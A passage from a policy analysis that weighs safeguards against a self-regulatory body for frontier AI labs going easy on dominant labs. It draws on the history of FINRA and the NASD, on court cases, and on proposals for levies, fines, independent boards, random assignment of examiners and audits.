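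A brokerage that overcharges its customers can pay them back, but Thomas notes that the harms that most worry the labs may be irreversible, so a penalty afterwards would come too late. Most of the proposals therefore focus on tests before release.

Leniency would then appear in decisions about releases rather than in punishments. Suppose a dominant lab's model and a startup's model both score 22 on a test of dangerous knowledge, where the limit is 20. The evaluator accepts the dominant lab's argument that the test exaggerates the danger and lets it release its model on time, but asks the startup for new safeguards and a second test, which takes three months. Neither company has been punished, so a study of sanctions would find equal treatment. Like the insurance commissioners' leniency, this would be hard to see from outside.

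## Which safeguards does the evidence support?

If an AI body clears a dominant lab's model too easily, the lab won't appeal, and the evaluators are unlikely to report themselves. Someone outside the body, most obviously a government supervisor, has to be able to find and reverse such decisions.

### A supervisor that inspects for itself

Supervision counteracts members' shared interest in weak enforcement, and the evidence for it is better than for most other safeguards. The NASD brought far more cases against its larger members after the SEC's staff began investigating, even before any reform. Van Koten and Ortmann's model predicts the same response to the threat of government investigations, and their experiments gave some support to that prediction.

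Legal authority alone achieves much less. The SEC already supervised the NASD in 1990, when the NASD's Trading Committee discussed the dealers' pricing convention and took no action. The SEC has also been more lenient with big brokerages in its own cases, so a supervisor may repeat the SRO's leniency.

Random checks would make supervision harder to evade. Suppose an AI body clears 12 models a year and the supervisor retests three of them at random. If the body was lenient with one model, the supervisor has a 25 per cent chance of retesting it. If the body was lenient with four, the chance of retesting at least one of them rises to about 75 per cent. Each retest costs money and may delay a release, but the supervisor doesn't need to repeat all of the body's work.

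Thomas would let the supervisor bring its own cases against labs and punish the SRO for neglecting its duties. The supervisor could also demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the SRO's answer is inadequate. Existing supervisors each have part of this power. The agency that oversees the electricity grid's SRO can order it to propose a standard but can't penalise a poor response, whereas the SEC can rewrite an SRO's rules.

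The supervisor would also need a legal right to test the models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by three former government and policy specialists, notes that labs now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. A lab that disliked an evaluator's last report could refuse that evaluator access to its next model.

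The main drawback is political. Thomas notes that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so any supervisor will be under political control and might favour a lab on good terms with the White House. Thomas would require the supervisor to give reasons for its rules and would let courts review disputes. These safeguards would help with harsh decisions, but less with lenient ones that nobody challenges.

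### Constitutional limits

A self-regulator that AI firms in the United States had to join would probably need a strong government supervisor anyway. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't give a private group power over unwilling firms unless public officials keep the final authority.

FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage, for violating a cease-and-desist order. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it, but in November 2024 a federal appeals court ordered FINRA to wait for that review (Sidley, *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update*, 2024). The court thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body can't expel a firm on its own authority.

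In June 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's wider challenge, which left FINRA's structure intact, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). FINRA proposed to delay expulsions and similarly severe sanctions until the SEC completed its review or the firm waived that review (FindKnowDo's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to FINRA Powers*).

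Alpine also argued that FINRA is a government agency, so the president must appoint its officers with the Senate's consent. A federal judge rejected this in April 2026, ruling that FINRA is a private entity (AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*). She had no jurisdiction over Alpine's claim to a jury trial. InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) reports that another appeals court has since raised doubts about cases without juries, although it ruled against the firm owner who had challenged FINRA's power over him. Jury trials would make contested cases more expensive, which would probably strengthen large firms' position in settlement talks.

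Supervision doesn't answer every objection. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, a paper for the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA is unconstitutional because its staff examine firms and enforce federal law without being appointed as the Constitution requires. In Morgan's view, an agency can't fix this by reviewing decisions afterwards. Thomas counts the board's independence from the president as one of the model's main advantages, but Morgan considers it the legal defect. The April ruling favours Thomas's position, but the Supreme Court hasn't settled the question.

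In *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, accepts that the government's lack of AI expertise is a serious argument for delegating power to private experts. But he calls the argument incomplete because audited self-regulation has repeatedly failed in similar ways and faces constitutional barriers (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026).

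According to the Cato Institute, more government review makes a private regulator more lawful but also brings back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. In the 1930s, SEC chairman William O. Douglas wanted the government to keep its power in reserve, like a shotgun "behind the door," and hoped never to use it. Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975 after finding gaps in how the exchanges regulated themselves.

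Cato would therefore divide the work. Private bodies would write standards and run tests. A federal agency would make any decision to block a model or exclude a lab, or would promptly review the decision before it took effect. Cato would also have separate bodies for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, each under an agency that knows the subject. That would stop one board from controlling everything, but the bodies would compete for the same few evaluators, and labs might look for the most lenient body.

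Requiring review before a sanction would also make it easier for staff to clear an AI model than to block it, because only a block would need approval. The supervisor should therefore also review a sample of clearances. It could issue urgent blocks itself, so that a dangerous model did not stay on the market during the review.

SAFA would avoid most of these constitutional problems if it stayed voluntary, because it could not force a lab to do anything. But it also could not stop a lab from leaving.

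### Levies that members can't withhold

FINRA's fees follow published formulas, and a brokerage can't stop paying them without leaving the business. A compulsory levy would protect an AI self-regulator in the same way if a founding member threatened to withdraw a third of the regulator's budget.

The case for a levy rests mostly on argument. The SEC worried about SROs that depended on a few members, but it called its evidence anecdotal. The SEC's leniency towards big brokerages shows that removing fees doesn't remove the other pressures. The Council on Foreign Relations compares labs that pay their evaluators to companies that pay for their own credit ratings, an arrangement that damaged trust during the 2008 financial crisis.

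*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that labs pay about 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. Each of the top companies would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so no lab could reward a lenient assessor with more work.

Pooling the money doesn't stop one lab from providing most of it. If one lab spent $100 billion and two others spent $19 billion each, the first would supply about 72 per cent of the fund. Contributions also aren't compulsory under the proposal, so a lab could still threaten to stop paying.

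Thomas proposes charging companies that supply computing power a percentage of spending on it and letting them pass the cost on. Congress would set upper and lower limits on the rate. This would spread the cost over many more customers and keep raising money from a lab even if it were in a dispute with the regulator. But Google would still have considerable influence, because it both sells computing power and develops models.

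The Council proposal would go further and keep industry money out of defining what counts as "safe" or "tested". Labs would instead pay for shared testing equipment. This addresses Nasdaq's problem, in which market makers helped write rules against their rivals, but someone else would have to fund the standards. Congress or charities could reduce that funding for reasons of their own.

A reserve would give a levy time to take effect. If an AI body cost $60 million a year and had one year's budget saved, it could lose a member that contributed $20 million a year and operate unchanged for three years. But members would then have less power to object to waste, so the levy needs an upper limit and the supervisor should approve the budget.

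### Fines that a large firm would notice

Scaling fines to revenue would make it harder for a large firm to treat them as a routine expense. FINRA already has higher fine ranges for larger firms, but the ranges don't rise in proportion to revenue. The argument for proportional fines is that the same fine takes a smaller share of a larger firm's revenue. The evidence reviewed here does not directly show that revenue-based fines would reduce misconduct at large firms or narrow the gap in discipline between large and small firms.

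A fine meant to deter a firm should be based on what the firm gains by breaking the rule. If a lab expects to earn $400 million by releasing a model before its tests are finished, and has a 50 per cent chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $800 million to make waiting more profitable. For a lab with $20 billion in revenue, that is 4 per cent of revenue. A smaller lab with $1 billion in revenue might gain $20 million in the same way. With the same chance of being caught, its fine would have to exceed $40 million, which is also 4 per cent. The same percentage works for both labs in this example because the gain is proportional to revenue.

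Basing fines on revenue works badly for a startup that spends $2 billion on a model before it has any customers, because 4 per cent of zero revenue is zero. An AI body could base fines on a share of revenue or a share of the model's computing cost, whichever is larger. It should also leave fines for late paperwork unchanged.

No formula for fines can make a voluntary body strict, because members can resign. In the earlier example, membership was worth $100 million a year more than it cost, so a lab would leave rather than pay a fine above that amount. An $800 million fine is possible only if the law prevents a lab from escaping it by resigning. Even then, delaying the release may be easier to justify than a fine, and a delay takes effect before any harm occurs.

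### Responsibility for individuals

Gadinis found that the SEC was much more likely to charge only the firm, and no individuals, when the brokerage was big. Charging only the firm lets managers settle with the shareholders' money. Requiring staff to identify the responsible people in every serious case, and to explain in writing any decision not to charge them, would make this leniency visible.

That evidence shows an existing difference between large and small firms, but it doesn't show what happens when a regulator charges more people at large firms. The rule could also widen the gap it is meant to close, because it is easier to identify who was responsible at a small firm. Written explanations would at least let an auditor compare large firms with small ones.

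For AI, Thomas suggests that each lab designate "safety officers", who might need a licence from the SRO to sign off on required tests. The licence would give them a professional reputation to protect, and they could take the licence to another employer. They would also sit on a committee that could contact the SRO's board directly.

If a chief executive releases a model over the safety officer's objection, revoking the officer's licence would punish the wrong person. The rule should require the executive who approves the release to sign as well, and let the officer record a dissent. Personal liability might also put good people off safety jobs, which are already hard to fill.

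### Who examines whom

Assigning staff to cases at random would stop large members from obtaining friendly examiners and stop staff from choosing cases at firms where they hope to work. The best evidence comes from arbitration. Customers' awards rose after FINRA limited how many arbitrator candidates each side could reject, though the financial crisis may have contributed. The result also concerns firms' advantage over customers rather than large firms' advantage over small ones.

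The evidence for randomly assigning examiners is less direct. Feinstein's tax study found large differences in how much evasion individual examiners detected, so it matters which examiner a firm gets. Random assignment would spread poor examiners evenly across large and small firms, though it wouldn't make them better. It would also let researchers see whether an examiner was unusually lenient with large firms.

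Assigning examiners at random can give them cases outside their expertise, such as sending a money-laundering specialist to examine a bond-pricing system. FINRA could avoid this by drawing at random from the people qualified for each type of case. Similarly, an AI body with four experts in biological risks could draw two of them for each test.

Rotation also matters because there are so few members. Koivula and Tlaie would move assessors to a different lab after a set period, as the UK requires for auditors of listed companies. They would also give assessors a protected way to report interference and punish companies that retaliated. But if all four biology experts want to work for the same lab, neither a random draw nor rotation will help much.

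### A board majority without industry ties

A board controls the budget, so members with a majority of its seats could underfund an investigation without voting on any individual case. The NASD's history shows that seats and votes can matter, but its reforms changed the board, the staff and the disciplinary committees at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the change to the board contributed.

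The label "public" may also mean little. In 2017 Stoltmann and Edwards, in *FINRA Governance Review*, examined the backgrounds of FINRA's public governors for the Public Investors Arbitration Bar Association (PIABA), whose members represent customers against brokerages. The board then had 13 public governors, 10 from the industry and FINRA's chief executive. PIABA had concerns about five of the 13:

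- The chairman was chief investment officer of the insurer Travelers and a director of a bank that owned a FINRA member. The NASD had first classed him as an industry governor and later, while he was still at Travelers, as a public one.
- One governor was co-chief executive of Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund. Under FINRA's own rules, that job would have disqualified her from serving as a public arbitrator.
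- Two were directors of investment companies that owned FINRA members, and held shares in them worth about $1.3 million and more than $500,000.
- One had spent two decades at Morgan Stanley, Deutsche Bank and the online broker E*Trade, and was a director of a company that had recently owned a FINRA member.

If these five had voted with the industry, the industry side would have had 15 votes and the public side eight. FINRA's by-laws barred public governors from having a "material business relationship" with a broker but did not define the phrase.

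FINRA responded that it had a "robust appointment process" and that every governor had to act objectively, whatever their affiliation. Its spokeswoman added that governors need to understand the issues FINRA faces, according to Financial Planning's *FINRA board rife with conflicts of interest, new report finds*. PIABA's members have an obvious interest in a board more sympathetic to customers. The study lists governors' ties but not how they voted. It shows that the safeguard was weak, but not that the five governors favoured the industry or its largest firms.

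Stoltmann and Edwards cite a 2012 GAO report, which found that the SEC, FINRA's supervisor, had periodically confirmed that FINRA's board had the right mix of seats but had not examined conflicts of interest or whether governors with conflicts stepped aside.

In November 2026, FINRA filed a proposal to end the public majority on its board. Industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two, and could hold majorities on the committees for finance, nominations and regulatory policy. According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), FINRA argues that the change would make the board more efficient and let it draw on more expertise, and that the NASD's sale of Nasdaq in 2006 removed the conflicts behind the 1996 reforms. FINRA also argues that its professional staff control enforcement and that the SEC still supervises it.

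The sale removed one conflict, since FINRA no longer owns the market where its members trade, but it didn't change who pays FINRA's fees. The public comment period ended on 4 December, according to the SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page.

How seats are divided by firm size also matters. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), large and small firms each elect three governors and mid-size firms elect one. That is one seat for every 52 large firms and one for every 949 small ones. But large firms employ about nine times as many representatives, so small firms have nine times as many seats per representative. Neither measure shows which firms get better treatment, though these seats would matter more if the industry held a majority on the board.

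Thomas recommends that an AI body have two or three more independent governors than industry governors. Members would elect the industry governors, so a dozen labs would not each need a seat. A candidate for an independent seat would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents, and the supervisor could veto the candidate.

This procedure should produce governors whom the labs respect, but it lets the labs block their most effective critics. In a body with three industry governors, any two could reject a candidate. A safer version would let the industry object publicly but not veto candidates. Alternatively, outside groups could choose the public governors, as Massachusetts regulators proposed in 2007 when they recommended that groups representing investors choose FINRA's. Universities, consumer groups and AI users could have a similar role.

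Any of these rules would need a clear definition of independence. It could exclude anyone who works for a lab, owns its shares, sits on its board or depends on it for research money. That would rule out some of the best-qualified people, who have all of those ties.

### Jobs after the regulator

A cooling-off period delays any reward an official might hope to get from a future employer. There is reasonably good evidence that such rewards can matter in some settings. For example, patent examiners favoured the firms that later hired them. A cooling-off period also makes inside information less useful, since the tests a former evaluator knows may have changed by the time she starts her new job.

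There is less reason to expect a typical cooling-off rule to solve the problem. FINRA's restrictions still let an examiner join a firm she has just examined, and the SEC's let Robert Khuzami advise his new colleagues behind the scenes. A general ban on industry jobs could even weaken enforcement. The SEC lawyers who later joined specialist defence firms had tougher enforcement records, and without the prospect of those jobs, some might have been less aggressive or never joined the SEC.

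An AI body could bar departing employees for a year from jobs at any lab whose model they had tested in the previous two years. They could still join an independent auditing firm. But with only three labs, most evaluators would soon have tested models from all of them, so the ban would shut them out of every lab.

Few engineers would accept a year without pay. If the body employs 60 engineers at $1 million a year and they stay four years on average, about 15 leave each year. Paying them for a year of waiting would cost $15 million, adding a quarter to the $60 million salary bill. Even with pay, the wait may deter people who fear that their skills will be out of date after a year away.

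Disclosure is less burdensome. The body could publish the name of each departing evaluator's new employer for, say, five years, and give the supervisor a list of that person's cases. Gadinis has proposed naming the officials involved in enforcement decisions, which would help outsiders match decisions with later jobs. But named staff might face harassment or avoid controversial cases. A supervisor could publish only the names of senior officials and keep those of junior staff private.

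Hiring records are useful as a safeguard only if someone reviews them, and the SEC's inspection reports rarely documented a review of the records it had requested from FINRA.

### Keeping enforcement away from lobbying

An organisation that promotes an industry has a reason to hide that industry's misconduct. The NASD is the clearest example, since it left the pricing convention to a dealers' trade association while it was promoting Nasdaq. This is strong evidence of the conflict because the SEC had access to internal records. The evidence that separating regulation from promotion helps is weaker, because the NASD made other reforms at the same time.

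Formal separation may not be enough either. CBOE's regulatory staff helped a member write its defence to the SEC, although their job was to investigate the member.

A short rule could bar an AI body from lobbying for its members, sharing staff with a group that does, or letting anyone hold posts at both. This counts against Thomas's original suggestion of building the body out of the Frontier Model Forum, unless the Forum's advocacy moves elsewhere. Thomas would also separate the staff who enforce rules from those who design tests, which would stop test designers from judging whether their own tests had worked. Such divisions would be expensive with 60 employees, and lawmakers would have one fewer source of technical advice.

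### Publishing every outcome

Self-regulators can hide leniency most easily in private warnings and closed cases. In van Koten's experiments, most self-regulators stopped enforcing once the government couldn't see whether they had kept their promises. This is good evidence for showing records of warnings and closed cases to a supervisor, but only indirect evidence for publishing them, since the experiments had no journalists or customers.

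FINRA could publish a yearly table for small, mid-size and large firms, showing the number of examinations, violations found, private warnings, cases closed without action and formal charges. The table could also show the penalties that staff first proposed and those they finally accepted. It would not need to name firms that received warnings, so firms would still have a reason to report their own mistakes. The table would help settle whether actions against large firms have fallen because more of their cases now end privately.

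A table of decisions by lab size would be nearly useless with only three labs, so an AI body would have to publish each decision separately, giving the model's score, the limit, any extra conditions, the length of the delay and the reasons. The labs could not be anonymous, which might make them less candid. According to the Council paper, test results could also be national-security secrets, and the body would be a prime target for spies. The body could withhold the dangerous details and publish the rest after a delay, while showing the supervisor everything immediately.

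### Outside audits with case data

An audit can detect unequal treatment whatever the cause, but its value depends on what the auditors are allowed to read. In 1996 the SEC found favouritism at the NASD because it had recordings, memos and rejected complaints. The 2026 review of FINRA's enforcement relied on meetings instead of case files. Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead* reports that FINRA appears open to the review's recommendations, but adopting them would not reveal whether large firms get milder treatment.

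An auditor could draw 100 detected violations at large firms and 100 at small ones, including those that ended in a warning. Outside reviewers would read each file with the firm's name and the outcome removed, then recommend a sanction. If FINRA had punished small firms about as severely as the reviewers recommended but large firms much less severely, it would have to explain the difference. Fully hiding each firm's identity would be difficult, since the size of a violation can reveal the size of the firm. The supervisor should choose the auditor, because an SRO that picks its own auditor can also limit what the auditor examines.

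Statistical comparisons won't work for an AI body with only a handful of cases. Instead, a second team could retest some models, or read the written results with the lab's name removed and decide whether each model should have passed. Cato similarly suggests cross audits to show which evaluators are too permissive or too strict. The extra tests would take up scarce experts' time, and reviewers might easily guess which lab made a model.

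Audits also need consequences. Joseph Hoefer, in the Washington Examiner, proposes that any compulsory AI regime expire after five years unless Congress renews it. This would give lawmakers a fixed deadline for demanding evidence. However, a body that might close in five years would find it harder to recruit staff, and a lab facing a serious case might try to delay it until the deadline.

### How the safeguards compare

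This section ranks safeguards by the strength of their evidence, starting with the strongest. Direct evidence shows that something similar to the safeguard changed enforcement or exposed unequal treatment. Indirect evidence shows that the problem exists, but not that the safeguard fixes it.

| Safeguard | Support | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor that inspects members and can overturn decisions | Direct | NASD cases against larger members rose once the SEC investigated | The SEC missed the problem for years and has been lenient itself |
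| Regular outside audits with case data | Direct | The SEC's access to NASD files exposed favouritism | That was a government investigation, not a routine audit |
| Random assignment | Direct for arbitrators, indirect for examiners | Awards rose after FINRA limited the parties' power to reject arbitrators | Concerns customers against firms, not large firms against small |
| Publication of all outcomes by member size | Indirect | SROs in experiments stopped enforcing when the government couldn't check | No test of public disclosure |
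| Separation of enforcement from lobbying | Indirect | The NASD protected the market it was promoting | Its reforms all came at once |
| Cooling-off periods and disclosure of later employers | Indirect | Patent examiners favoured future employers | SEC lawyers who left for specialist firms were tougher |
| Board majority without industry ties | Indirect | Market makers influenced the NASD's regulation | PIABA found industry ties among FINRA's public governors |
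| Liability for responsible individuals | Indirect | The SEC more often charged only the firm when the firm was big | Could fall hardest on small firms' owners |
| Compulsory levies set in advance | Argument alone | The SEC's concern about dependence on a few payers | The SEC called its evidence anecdotal |
| Fines scaled to revenue | Argument alone | Current fines are tiny relative to large firms' revenue | Revenue is only a rough guide to what a firm gained |
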